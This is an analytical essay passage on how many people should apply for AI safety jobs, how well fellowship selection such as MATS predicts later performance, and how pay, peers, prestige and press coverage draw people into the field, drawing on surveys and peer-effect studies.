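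MacKinlay concluded, more alarmingly, that if the tail is heavy, far too many people will apply even when they allow for displacement. In the revised model, the best pool is about 11,600 people, but applicants keep coming until there are about 178,000. The corresponding figures in the first draft were about 30,000 and more than 400,000. These figures illustrate a mechanism and aren't predictions, because Alice's salary, her donations and the shape of the tail are all assumed. In the first draft, too few people apply if the tail is light.

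The gap between 11,600 and 178,000 also depends on a questionable shortcut. According to MacKinlay, it is best for the field if people stop applying once another applicant adds less than $18,000 a year, whereas Alice has reason to continue until that figure falls to $690. But the $18,000 threshold is right only for a search that never ends, and for a six-month search it is about $3,000. The $690 is Alice's cost for one application, spread over the life of the job, and she would make about twelve. The draft's appendix assumes that each application has about the same chance of success as all twelve combined.

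Charging Alice for all twelve applications raises the $690 to about $8,300. That is more than $3,000, so she would give up sooner than is best for the field, whether the tail is heavy or light. Someone who counts only the value they add, and whose own costs are higher than the public's, has no reason to apply too often. Overcrowding comes from people who count the job's whole value, and MacKinlay's warning still applies to them. It also applies to advice organisations that judge themselves by how many people they persuade to apply, because these organisations don't pay for the failed attempts.

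### Can employers pick out the best?

All these models assume that employers can rank applicants correctly. If employers chose at random, the average hire would be no better than the average rejected applicant, and a larger pool would bring no benefit, even if a few applicants were far better than the rest. When 80,000 Hours added measurement error to its simulations, the gaps between candidates shrank.

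MATS has unusually good evidence on how well selection measures predict later performance, because it can compare applications with the ratings that mentors later gave the fellows. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* looked at a commercial coding test in the three rounds from winter 2024–25 to winter 2026. The test predicted admission fairly well. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But among those admitted, the correlation between test scores and mentors' ratings was close to zero in every round (−0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, with 57 to 71 fellows in each).

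Other parts of the application predicted mentors' ratings better. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined the coding test with education, background and, in the two later rounds, reviewers' scores for such things as research independence and publications. These explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in mentors' ratings. MATS summarises this as less than 25%, which is true of only one round. The two higher figures are probably inflated, because with about seven predictors and only 55 to 67 fellows, chance alone would explain 11% to 13% of the variance. A quarter is therefore a reasonable guess at the upper limit.

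If application data explain a quarter of the variance in performance, the correlation between predicted and actual performance is 0.5. A score with that correlation is useful, but it can easily misrank people near the cutoff. Suppose a programme admits the top 5% of applicants by such a score, and that both the score and performance are normally distributed. The average person admitted scores 0.42 standard deviations higher than someone just below the cutoff, but the expected difference in performance is only half that. The person just below the cutoff has about a 43% chance of outperforming a typical fellow.

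For an applicant who just misses a place, rejection is weak evidence of lacking ability. The 63 people on the MATS waiting list in summer 2026 may well have included some who would have outperformed people with offers. But the smaller the real difference between two applicants, the less it matters which of them got in, which is less welcome news for the one who did.

There is some sign of this among applicants who failed the main process. According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, 14 summer 2026 applicants fell short at the second stage but advanced because they were trainees of Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs a separate selection process. Mentors ranked 57% of them, compared with 11% of a larger group that MATS had added to fill out the later stages. But most of those rankings came through Nanda's own process, so they may reflect his training or what he looks for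 rather than how good the other rejected applicants were.

### Only the people who got in have ratings

These correlations have a serious weakness because mentors rate only the fellows, who have already passed several rounds of selection and so differ much less from one another than the applicants did. Statisticians call this range restriction. For example, height may predict little about who plays best in a professional basketball league, where everyone is tall, even though it is a huge advantage in the general population.

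The distortion can be large. If a score correlated at 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and MATS admitted the top 5% by that score alone, the correlation among fellows would be only about 0.2. A sample of 60 or 70 people could easily miss a correlation that small. MATS selected on much more than the coding test, so it restricted the range of coding scores less than in this example. Across the three rounds, which cover 198 fellows, the correlation averages about −0.09, so even a true correlation of 0.2 among fellows is unlikely.

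Selection can also push a correlation below zero. A poor programmer gets into MATS only by being strong in something else, such as knowledge of the safety literature, whereas an excellent programmer can get in without that. Coding skill and other strengths will then be negatively correlated among fellows, even if they are unrelated among applicants. This could explain why fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for commitment to the mission in all three rounds, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.33.

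The same problem affects a test that MATS didn't design. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compared applicants' overall MATS scores with their scores on a five-hour engineering exercise used by a group of mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI. Among the 87 people who finished the exercise, the correlation was 0.05, but the plausible range ran from −0.17 to 0.26. MATS points out that everyone invited had already passed several stages of selection.

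A score can look less accurate when it is tested only on people who have already been screened. MATS's overall score predicted whom mentors would rank with an accuracy of 0.82 among all applicants to the empirical research track, but 0.68 among those who reached the mentors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Part of the drop comes from range restriction, meaning that scores varied less among the applicants who reached the mentors. The rest arises because 0.82 overstates the score's accuracy, as applicants with low scores never reached the mentors and so had almost no chance of being ranked.

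Medical educators have struggled with this for longer. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues compared applications to five American emergency medicine programmes with later assessments of the doctors who got in. They found that the usual selection factors didn't correlate with performance. As with MATS, nobody could assess the doctors who had been turned away.

So the data give little reason to think employers can rank the top fifty applicants correctly, but employers may still be able to tell the top fifty from the bottom five hundred. MATS plans to give the coding test less weight or drop it. That seems reasonable when choosing between finalists but riskier in the first round of screening, where the test might still keep out people who can't program well enough to run an experiment. To check whether it does, MATS could use a lottery to admit a few applicants from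 just below the cutoff and compare their ratings with everyone else's.

The ratings aren't a perfect measure either. MATS (2026) found that mentors' scores for the four qualities they rate mostly rise and fall together, as if each mentor based all four on one overall impression. Mentors may also compare fellows with those they have had before. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds, but a mentor who expects more each year could give the same 7 to a stronger person. The rounds with ratings are also a weak test of whether a larger crowd brings better fellows, because the last had only slightly more applicants per fellow than the first.

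### The price of another try

If luck partly decides who is accepted, trying again makes sense as long as applying takes little time. One fellowship that accepts about 3.5% of applicants estimates that an application takes two to four hours. At that rate, 1,000 applicants would spend about 3,000 hours, or more than a year and a half of one person's work, applying for 35 places. That is a substantial amount of time, but small compared with the work 35 fellows will do.

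An applicant loses much more in a long search. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes one person's move into AI safety, which began full time in March 2025 and consisted mostly of applications for about seven months. It advises people in that position to start doing useful work without waiting for a job. An applicant in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* had tried for about 25 posts. Each drew hundreds of candidates, and one drew more than 1,200. The applicant asked whether months of interviews and custom work tests were worth it if a quicker process would find someone decent.

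Whether the later stages of hiring are worth the time they take depends on what employers learn from them. A fifth interview that can't separate two good finalists wastes everyone's time. But an employer probably learns more from a paid trial of several days than from an application form, and a bad hire is especially harmful to a small organisation. 80,000 Hours uses such trials and accepts that it can consider fewer people as a result. It is probably fairest to give many applicants a short first stage and very few a long final one.

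The best number of applicants therefore depends heavily on how people apply. In the exponential model, it was 12 per post when each failure cost $25,000. If people instead spend three hours applying in the evenings and value their time at $100 an hour, each failure costs $300 and the best number is about 1,000. MacKinlay leaves out the time it takes to read the applications, because employers who receive too many tend to stop reading. Even so, a thousand people who apply while keeping their jobs may do less damage in total than fifty who resign first.

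MacKinlay therefore advises people like Alice to apply for a few jobs before leaving their own. A career-transition grant can pay for part of the search, and MacKinlay would treat a refusal as a reason to stay in the current job. That may read too much into one decision, since a grantmaker working from a short form is unlikely to predict performance much better than MATS does. But without a grant, Alice would have to pay the $25,000 herself, and she could donate that money instead. A failed attempt costs far less for a student with no salary to give up and no donations to suspend, so the same odds can justify trying.

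## What draws people into AI safety besides the argument for it?

In models like MacKinlay's, people apply for a job after comparing its value with what they would give up by trying. Real applicants have also heard about the field from somebody, seen what it pays, and noticed which careers their friends admire. People in and around effective altruism have described these influences in detail, and most of the descriptions are plausible, but hardly anyone has measured how strong the influences are. Surveys show that the movement's more involved members care more about risks to the long-term future, such as AI. This could be because good arguments persuaded them, because their friends did, or because people who disagreed left.

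### From giving money to working on AI

The movement's career advice has changed several times. In the early years, many members concluded that good causes were mainly short of money, so they took well-paid jobs to donate (earning to give). Richard Ngo recounts in *The career and the community* that the movement next told people to work on the problems directly, because it was short of talent. Talented graduates understandably thought this meant them, and a number became disillusioned when they couldn't find jobs at the movement's organisations. By 2019, 80,000 Hours was trying to correct this impression by saying that the movement lacked particular skills, such as the ability to do excellent safety research. Ngo worried that people would misread "skills" just as they had misread "talent", and neglect the contacts and credentials that also make someone influential.

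AI rose up the list of causes over the same period. Benjamin Todd described the change in a May interview with Qureshi (2026), *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*. Around 2015 or 2016, OpenAI had just started, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was fairly new, and the program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. 80,000 Hours then put out something like "a mini call to action" to work on AI, according to its transcript of the interview. Todd didn't follow it himself because he thought that building the effective altruism movement suited his skills better, and that a community of people who wanted to do good in general could switch causes if another problem turned out to be more pressing. He now almost wishes he had.

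80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also researched careers in many other areas. In 2025 it announced, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that it would do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI. It thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, and that there was limited time to influence the outcome before laws and norms became fixed. It would keep its old articles online and go on listing other jobs, though with a higher bar. It acknowledged that this would leave other causes more neglected, and encouraged people to start new advice projects for them.

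Some readers of the announcement on the EA Forum were dismayed. One commenter, Rocky, found the new direction valuable but wanted it to have a separate name and organisation. Rocky argued that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building up trust and a prominent place in search results, and that no small newcomer could soon replace it as a guide to several causes. Rocky also argued that a short deadline makes other work more urgent. If transformative AI is five years away, experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics need to do their best work now, whether or not they believe in the deadline. 80,000 Hours replied that a second website was still possible, but that the existing one didn't convey how urgent its staff thought AI was. It admitted that a narrower focus might lose some of its traditional audience and so even reduce its effect on AI.

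The announcement also said, in one easily missed sentence, that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI. In September 2026 the menu of the 80,000 Hours website listed nine AI-focused career paths, then eight "other top paths", the fourth of which was earning to give. Global health and factory farming were still on the list of core problems.

Recent advice also addresses a wider range of people. In the interview, Todd said that organisations now badly need people in operations and communications, and that people without a background in AI can get into such roles, or into policy, within a couple of months. The applicant described earlier, however, spent eight months in a single hiring process. In November 2026, *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) addressed people who can't switch careers at all. Wiblin, who also works for 80,000 Hours, argued that politicians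 fear public opinion, and that the public could have more influence than the AI companies if voters cared about AI as much as they say they worry about it. Nine months earlier, Nick had asked for roughly this kind of advice, which doesn't assume that people who worry about AI must apply for a job.

### Pay and paid opportunities

In 2023 a community organiser listed incentives that might push people towards AI safety and other work on existential risk for reasons unrelated to its merits. The organiser was sympathetic to such work and running a trial of career support for people entering it. The first incentive was pay, which was very good by charity standards and, for some junior posts, within 30% of what a company would offer. Well-funded organisations could also promise more security. Salaries at some employers have since risen further, as METR's job advertisements show.

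How strongly pay attracts someone depends on what they would do otherwise. MacKinlay's Alice would take a large pay cut to move into AI safety, so money can't be what draws her. A graduate who would be equally happy working on malaria might well choose AI for the salary. Someone already in AI safety may find that an AI company offers even more for making its models more capable. A participant in the discussion of the organiser's list found this last incentive the most worrying and wanted to know how many people had joined companies to work on safety and later moved to capabilities, but nobody there had figures.

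Employers who are short of people normally raise wages, and if the work is as valuable as they think, the higher wages move people to where they do more good. But a few donors supply most of the charitable money in AI safety, so a high salary at a non-profit is good evidence of what those donors believe but weak evidence that they are right. The organiser thought people were taking large grants as a sign of large impact, as if many independent funders had set the amounts. Salaries also partly reflect competition with AI companies for the same engineers, which has nothing to do with how much good a job does.

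Funded courses and retreats probably matter more to students than salaries do. The organiser counted far more of them for AI and other long-term risks than for other causes. They included grants for changing career, summers in the San Francisco Bay Area, paid introductory programmes for young people, and centres at universities such as Stanford and Harvard. The nearest equivalent for other causes was an incubator for new charities that took about twenty people a round. The organiser also estimated that the longtermist team at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) provided 90% of that funder's spending on building the movement. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future should be a major priority. The organiser wrote the list quickly and expected some details to be wrong, but the imbalance was too large for a few mistakes to explain.

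The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and that this had produced a supply of trained people for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The first step into the field has also become easy. cleverhack's map of programmes lists only those that pay a stipend, cover costs or are free, and most explicitly accept applicants without a doctorate or earlier publications in machine learning.

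A student with a free summer might therefore compare ten funded weeks in Berkeley with an unpaid search for a charity to help. Choosing Berkeley doesn't require much of a view about AI. The summer could still show them whether the work suits them, and if it doesn't, they have lost one summer. The organiser worried more about people who stop looking elsewhere. Even those who had settled on biosecurity or AI tended to overlook master's degrees, professional societies and ordinary machine-learning jobs, because these weren't labelled as part of the movement.

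Mentors were the one exception on the organiser's list, because established causes had more experienced people for newcomers to learn from than AI safety did. But the scarcity of mentors can also attract people. A MATS fellow regularly meets a researcher whom most outsiders would struggle to get a reply from, and an ambitious student may value that access more than the stipend.

### Advice that nobody wrote down

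In *The career and the community*, Ngo argues that published advice competes with the advice young people pick up from those they admire, which influences them more. Critics have often accused 80,000 Hours of misleading people, and 80,000 Hours has often responded by pointing to an earlier article that gave the right advice. Ngo took no position on who was right.

In the movement Ngo describes, the people who give out money and advice work at its organisations. They are older than most members and well connected. They speak warmly of their work because they believe in it, and they don't want to criticise their friends' employers. Students like them and want to stay around them. Each organisation also wants as many applicants as possible so that it can choose the best. Together these motives create a general impression that such jobs are obviously a good idea, without anyone having to lie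 or exaggerate. As more people apply, each job becomes more selective and prestigious, and others take the number of applicants as a sign that the job must be worth having.

While looking for work, Ngo was confident that getting into AI safety would be easy. He couldn't remember reading this in any 80,000 Hours article, and thought he had absorbed it mostly from the students around him.

A newcomer's account from 2026, *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, shows the same channel at work in a more careful form. Madeleine L (2026) collected advice mainly from one-to-one conversations at an effective altruism conference in Oxford, and summarized it as "Do things. Ideally with other people." Madeleine L treats the suggestions as possibilities to test, and notes that many came up in several conversations. They may not have been independent, though, because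 people at the conference may have heard the same advice from each other at an earlier one. The conversations were also about how to enter the field. Someone deciding whether to enter it would have needed to speak to people who had decided against it, and such people don't usually attend these conferences.

### Standing that depends on a career

Effective altruists once admired people who earned to give. Then donations came to seem less useful, and earning to give became uncool, though Ngo recalls no leading figure explicitly criticizing it. Someone who kept giving away a tenth of their salary did as much good as before but got less praise.

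There is a serious case for basing respect on a person's work. A group that exists to do good has to admire people for something, and if it isn't for doing a lot of good, it will probably be for wealth, charm or seniority. Respect can also make up for lost income, so Alice might accept her pay cut more readily among friends who think she has done something worthwhile. Kwa's view is that a person trying to do the most good needs a reason not to work on AI safety. This rests on a similar thought, that the community would be insincere if it believed AI was the most important problem and treated every career as equally good.

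Ngo objects that careers are risky. If a community respects people according to how much good they do, someone whose project fails loses their friends' respect as well as several years of work. That makes it safest to get a job at an organisation everyone already respects, even when a riskier plan would do more good on average. If people are instead admired for getting into a programme like MATS, more than 2,000 applicants can miss out on that admiration in a single round.

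Respecting people for making a sensible attempt would avoid most of this harm. This is harder than respecting them for their job title, because others usually can't see how good a failed attempt was. Ngo suggests telling people explicitly that they remain welcome if their plan doesn't work out, and praising them for doing lots of good instead of measuring how far they fall short of the most they could do.

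The organiser described a subtler pressure, in which people who agree with the movement's prevailing view face fewer questions than people who disagree. At a party, a student who plans to work on AI safety may be introduced to somebody useful, while a student who plans to work on tuberculosis gets asked whether they have considered AI. Each person asking may be curious and polite, but after six such conversations only the second student has had to defend their choice, so the first may well have thought about theirs less.

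### Friends in the same office

Transformer reports that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without several close friends, colleagues and lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. Some researchers in effective altruist and rationalist circles live with, date and talk online to only other members of those circles. Much of this arose innocently, because the field was small and worked almost alone for close to a decade, and its members needed to share information quickly.

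Friends can persuade someone to join AI safety and help them get hired. Alex Altair, a researcher who had recently recruited for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows, because he has to vet a stranger from scratch. Employers elsewhere in the field also give great weight to recommendations from people they trust. Someone with three housemates in AI safety therefore hears the arguments more often, and has better odds if they apply, than someone equally convinced by a book in a town where nobody else has read it. Personal ties may also keep people from leaving, since a researcher who loses faith in the work might have to explain this to a partner who does it too.

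But these friendships don't show that anyone joined because of them. People make friends at work, so most would have friends in AI safety after five years even if they had known nobody there when they joined. Transformer compares them to academics, who marry each other so often that they have a name for the trouble couples have finding jobs at the same university. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to ask people whom they knew in the field before they joined.

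Close ties also influence where people work once they join the field. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes moving from the field's largest funder to one of the companies whose technology the funder worries about, to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, sees a danger in such closeness and thinks other people should take the lead. Williams's unease is understandable even if one accepts Carlsmith's reasons for moving. A newcomer whose mentors and friends work at AI companies is more likely to hear the case for joining one from people they like than the case against it.

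In a 2024 ethnographic study, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined from outside how members of the AI safety community come to accept claims as known. They looked at its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that building the community and producing knowledge support each other. For instance, a student might meet the arguments on a forum, get advice from a careers service that shares them, win a prize for an essay that develops them, and later write the forum posts that the next student reads. This kind of study is good at showing how several mild influences can add up, but it can't show how many people would have joined anyway. Many established sciences also train their own successors.

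### A year of headlines

Press coverage may also draw people in, and AI safety got plenty of it in 2026. In September the British researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a series of posts that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), the resignation went viral within the week. TIME's *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) presented the resignation as having drawn public attention to AI safety, and The Verge published *Inside the suddenly explosive world of AI safety* (2026) the same month.

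Campaigners had been seeking a mass audience for some time. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI, a campaign group, sponsored an episode of the popular science channel SciShow that got 1.8 million views. This kind of recruitment reaches far more people than a retreat for thirty students, including people with no friends in the field.

No one yet knows whether the attention will bring in more workers. Applications to MATS were already growing quickly before the September headlines, so the headlines can't have caused that growth. If they did attract more people, applications to later programmes should jump. Coxon's story might also change where people want to work, since a reader who finds it convincing may prefer a campaign or an independent evaluator to Anthropic.

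News coverage could attract people through both prestige and fear. Todd told Qureshi that even on a selfish level he feels "a bit less stressed" when he is doing his part. Relieving stress is an understandable reason to want to help, but it isn't a good guide to how to help, because a job in AI safety may relieve someone's anxiety whether or not it reduces the risk.

### What the surveys have measured

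The EA Survey has asked effective altruists which causes they prioritize since 2015, when global health and poverty was clearly the top cause. Their ratings of AI risk have risen steadily since it first appeared in the survey. Between 2022 and 2024, only AI and animal welfare gained support, while climate change and mental health fell to their lowest ratings so far.

The movement hasn't become unanimous. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, for each cause in the 2024 survey, at least half of respondents thought it should receive significant resources or more. Even climate change, which a large group would give little or nothing, was near the top for more than a third. If social pressure towards AI were overwhelming, nine years should have produced more agreement.

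But in the 2019 survey, Rethink Priorities found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks, which include AI. So about 23% of all respondents had switched to those causes. The figures don't show whether they switched because of an argument, a job offer or a friend.

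Survey respondents also reported where they first heard of effective altruism. In 2024, about 18% named a personal contact and about 8% a local or university group, so roughly a quarter came in through people they met. LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI risk has long been a main topic, fell from 39% of first contacts in 2014 to less than 10%. Support for work on AI grew even though a smaller share of members came from the place most likely to have convinced them beforehand. The growth probably came both from what happened after people joined and from increasing worry about AI outside the movement.

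More engaged people are more likely to favour long-term causes. In one year's survey, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave top priority only to a long-term cause, compared with 26% of the less engaged. People may adopt the community's views as they spend more time in it, or those who already favour long-term causes may be more likely to become highly engaged. In the invented example below, nobody changes their mind, but half of the people who favour long-term causes become highly engaged, compared with a fifth of everyone else.

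| | Favour long-term causes | Favour something else | Share favouring long-term causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All newcomers | 260 | 740 | 26% |
| Those who become highly engaged | 130 | 148 | 47% |

People might leave in this pattern for good reasons or bad ones. Someone who cares most about malaria may find more useful colleagues in global health, or may get tired of defending that priority socially. Departures can't explain the whole gap, since 42% of the 2019 respondents reported a change of cause, but nobody can tell from these surveys how much of it comes from persuasion and how much from people leaving. Rethink Priorities itself warned readers of the 2019 results against inferring too strong a link between involvement and priorities.

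### The people nobody interviews

Most of the other evidence is testimony, mostly from people who stayed in the field. Todd observed that people who followed the 2016 advice to work on AI now often hold senior positions in non-profits, safety teams or government. This is probably true of those he still meets, but he is much less likely to hear about people who took the same advice, failed to get a job and returned to other work.

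More careful inquiries have the same limitation. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field whether its community had made any big mistakes, and told them to answer from their own view of the world rather than defer to others. This is a good way to get independent opinions from the people interviewed, but it leaves out those who left because they thought the whole enterprise was a mistake. Carlsmith, who was speaking only for himself, says he shared his post with the communications staff of both his old and new employers before publishing it. Few people who move between organisations in a small field can safely be entirely blunt about either one.

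First-hand accounts could understate or overstate how much social pressure draws people into AI safety, because some people's experiences are missing from them. Some who joined under pressure will have burned out and left, so the accounts of those who remain make the pressure seem milder than it was. But people who write essays about incentives tend to have noticed a problem, while someone who weighed the arguments, joined and was content has little reason to write one. Hardly anyone can say reliably why they joined, either. A researcher who heard the arguments from a close friend, found them convincing and then received a grant will remember the arguments, because they sound more like a reason for joining than the friendship or the grant does.

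A better study would record newcomers' views and friendships when they first attend a course, then follow all of them for several years, including those who drop out. Programmes that turn away qualified people could also compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed a place. That comparison would show how much a funded summer changes a person's career, though not whether the change is for the better.

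### People who came without the pulls

None of these pulls can explain how the field began. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and until quite recently most academics considered such work "very fringe", as the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". People who joined in those years gave up standing among their colleagues and had few job prospects, though they may have had the support of a small circle of friends. Their choice is good evidence that the arguments alone can persuade some people to join.

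It is much weaker evidence about the people who came later. McAleese's counts imply that almost two-thirds of the 2025 workforce had arrived in the previous three years, even if nobody left in between. By then the stipends, retreats and crowded offices were all in place.

Some recent entrants have also given up a lot. Experienced professionals interviewed about trying to enter AI safety kept applying even though employers didn't know how to judge them, and neither pay nor an easy welcome explains their persistence. Others came to care about the subject by working on it. Todd's example, in the 80,000 Hours interview, is Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy and was most interested in the philosophy of mind. She tried several kinds of work, including applying behavioural science to policy in a government-linked team, and later moved into AI ethics. She went on to lead AI policy at the Centre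 for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and now finds the subject fascinating. Becoming interested only after she chose the work doesn't seem to have made her worse at it.

Supporters of the movement can fairly argue that if its members believed AI might kill everyone, it would have been strange to offer no grants, retreats or particular respect to people who tried to prevent it. Medical schools also give prizes, and malaria charities also tell their staff that the work matters. Ngo, who wrote the best-known criticism of the movement's implicit recommendations, called its ability to coordinate its greatest strength. He worked in AI safety and thought it very important, but would encourage most people to move into it only if they were fascinated by AI or by building things, or thought they could become fascinated. A student can test that interest in a few weekends at home, before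 any friend, funder or mentor has a stake in the result.

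## Do people who follow their peers choose worse?

Sometimes they do. Italian students who seem to have copied their classmates' choice of degree earned less than those who followed their own strengths. But American business students whose classmates included experienced founders started fewer companies that failed. Much of the difference probably comes from how much the peers knew. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study on people entering AI safety, so the evidence comes from other careers, laboratory experiments and a simple mathematical model.

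### Fitting in and finding out

People may agree with a group because they want it to accept them, or because they think it knows something they don't. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard called the first normative influence and the second informational influence. A student might say at dinner that AI is the world's most important problem. The influence is normative if the student says it to avoid disappointing the others at the table, and informational if the student says it because three of them have studied the question for years. The two usually occur together.

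Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate them by asking 101 students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The right answer was easy to see, but in 24 of the 36 rounds, three supposed participants all gave the same wrong answer. Actors played these participants in person, while in the anonymous versions an accomplice simulated their answers with lights. The table shows how often students went along with the error.

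| Situation | Average errors out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.1 |
| Anonymous, behind partitions | 5.9 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.5 |
| Face to face, after writing down their own answer | 1.7 |
| Anonymous, after writing down their own answer | 1.4 |

Anonymity reduced the errors by only about a sixth. Some students hadn't realised that nobody could identify them, so full anonymity might have helped more. Many of the remaining errors probably occurred because students took the others' answers as evidence, since three people who agree about a line are normally right.

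More surprisingly, errors doubled when there was a prize of a pair of theatre tickets for each member of the five most accurate groups, even though this gave everybody a reason to answer correctly. Seven of the fifteen students in this version mentioned feeling an obligation to the rest of the group, compared with none in the version without a prize. A circle of effective altruists also has a shared goal and members who don't want to let each other down, so wanting the group to get the right answer may not protect them from conforming.

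But judging a line takes a few seconds, and these students barely knew each other. Whether AI matters more than malaria is a much harder question. Deutsch and Gerard expected people to be easier to influence when they were unsure of their own judgement. They also expected people to trust others' answers less when the question was hard for everyone, but they had no data on this.

### Classmates and the choice of a degree

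Two friends may both go into AI safety because one persuaded the other, or because both loved computer science, which is how they met. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers look for settings where people don't choose their peers.

*Be as Careful of the Company You Keep as of the Books* (De Giorgi, Pellizzari and Redaelli, 2009) followed 1,141 students who entered Bocconi University in Milan in 1998. They took nine compulsory courses in their first three semesters, and for each course a computer randomly assigned every student to a class of about 200 students on average. The students then chose between business and economics, and only 13% chose economics.

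De Giorgi and colleagues counted two students as peers if they had shared classes in at least four of the seven courses studied, which gave each student about eleven peers. One more peer choosing economics raised a student's own chance of choosing it by 7.4 percentage points. That is a large increase given that 13% of students chose economics, but the typical student had only about one peer who chose it, so adding one doubled the number.

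Even when classes are assigned at random, classmates share a lecturer, who might persuade them all to choose the same subject. De Giorgi and colleagues therefore used the classmates of classmates. Suppose Bea shares some classes with Ana and others with Carlo. If Carlo arrives keen on economics, he may make Bea keener, and Bea may then influence Ana. Because Ana and Carlo never share a class, a good lecture they both attended can't explain the link between them.

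The 7.4 points come from tracing such chains. A simpler comparison gave an effect only a fifth or a sixth as large, which could have been chance, so the result depends heavily on the method. However, the effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the real classes with imaginary ones, as it should if real classmates caused it. The influence was clearest among students who had arrived without a firm preference for economics.

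They then compared the outcomes of two groups. "Peer-driven" students chose the subject that was unusually popular among their peers despite having done relatively better in the other one, and "ability-driven" students did the reverse. The peer-driven students got slightly lower grades afterwards, earned about 13% less in their first job, and were 13 percentage points more likely to report a problem at work. The journal version, *Identification of social interactions through partially overlapping peer groups* (2010), also reports worse grades, pay and job satisfaction.

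This second finding is weaker than the first. The university assigned classmates at random, but students chose whether to follow them. De Giorgi and colleagues adjusted for admission tests, family income and many other factors, but students who ignore their own grades may differ from others in unrecorded ways. The study had job data for only 448 of the 1,027 graduates. A fifth of the students also chose against both their grades and their peers, so something else must have guided many of these decisions. Some students may have accepted lower pay to study with their friends.

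The peers at Bocconi were mostly beginners who knew little more about the two degrees than the people they influenced. Members of a university AI safety group in its first term are in much the same position. A member who is excellent at biology and only fairly good at programming could easily end up in machine learning because the other members are going there.

But people who earn less after following their peers don't necessarily do less good. Suppose the biologist would be 13% less productive in AI safety than in pandemic prevention, but that equally productive work does twice as much good in AI safety. Following the group would then increase the good they do by 74%. If the two problems were equally pressing, it would reduce it by 13%. So whether the friends' influence did harm depends on whether they were right about how pressing AI safety is.

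### How students learn to want consulting jobs

The Bocconi figures don't show how a classmate's choice becomes attractive. Binder, Davis and Bloom (2016), in *Career Funneling*, asked 56 students and recent graduates of Harvard and Stanford how they chose their careers. Nearly half of the 2014 Harvard graduates who took jobs went into finance, consulting or technology. Yet only two of the 56 interviewees knew much about finance when they arrived at university, and none knew about consulting.

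They learned from older students, career clubs and employers' expensive autumn recruiting. One graduate, whom Binder and colleagues call Nathan, had been heading for public service. He described a "stampede" to apply, which he joined without knowing what he would miss by staying out. He ended up in banking. Others treated an offer as a measure of how they ranked among their classmates. The firms also promised training and a secure income to people anxious about leaving university.

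Once these jobs became prestigious, taking any other job began to look like failure. A Stanford graduate who cared deeply about education decided against training as a teacher because she felt someone with her degree couldn't "just" teach.

In a Harvard survey that Binder and colleagues cite, 31% of final-year students were going into finance or consulting, but only about 6% wanted to be in those fields in ten years. Many may have been taking jobs they didn't want, but some probably had a sensible plan to spend two years learning and then move on.

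Interviews like these can't show what the same students would have done on a quieter campus. Binder and colleagues also found many of their interviewees through career clubs, whose members had probably had more contact with recruiters than most students.

Like these jobs, AI safety fellowships have fixed deadlines, a series of tests, low acceptance rates and names that friends recognise. A student who has been winning competitions since childhood may want a place at MATS for the same reasons that a classmate wants one at McKinsey. But without friends in AI safety, this student might just follow the much larger crowd going into banking. If following friends into AI safety keeps someone out of a consulting job they never wanted, peer pressure may have improved their choice.

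### Founders in the classroom

Peers can also discourage people from a choice, sometimes for good reasons. Harvard Business School divides its students into sections of 80 to 95 people, who spend their first year in the same classroom. The school's computer program balances the sections by sex, nationality, previous industry and other traits, but not by who has already founded a company. Some sections therefore had no former founders and others had as many as twelve.

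*With a Little Help from My (Random) Friends* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2013) used the records of 5,897 Harvard students who graduated between 1997 and 2004. It found that two or three more founders in a section cut the share of other students who started a company from 3.9% to 2.9%. Earlier studies, by contrast, had found that people whose colleagues or neighbours start companies are more likely to start one themselves.

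The whole drop came from companies that failed. Lerner and Malmendier found no fall in the number of successful companies, which they defined as those that went public, sold for more than $5 million, or reached 50 employees or $5 million in yearly revenue. But only 26 people in the sample had founded one, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

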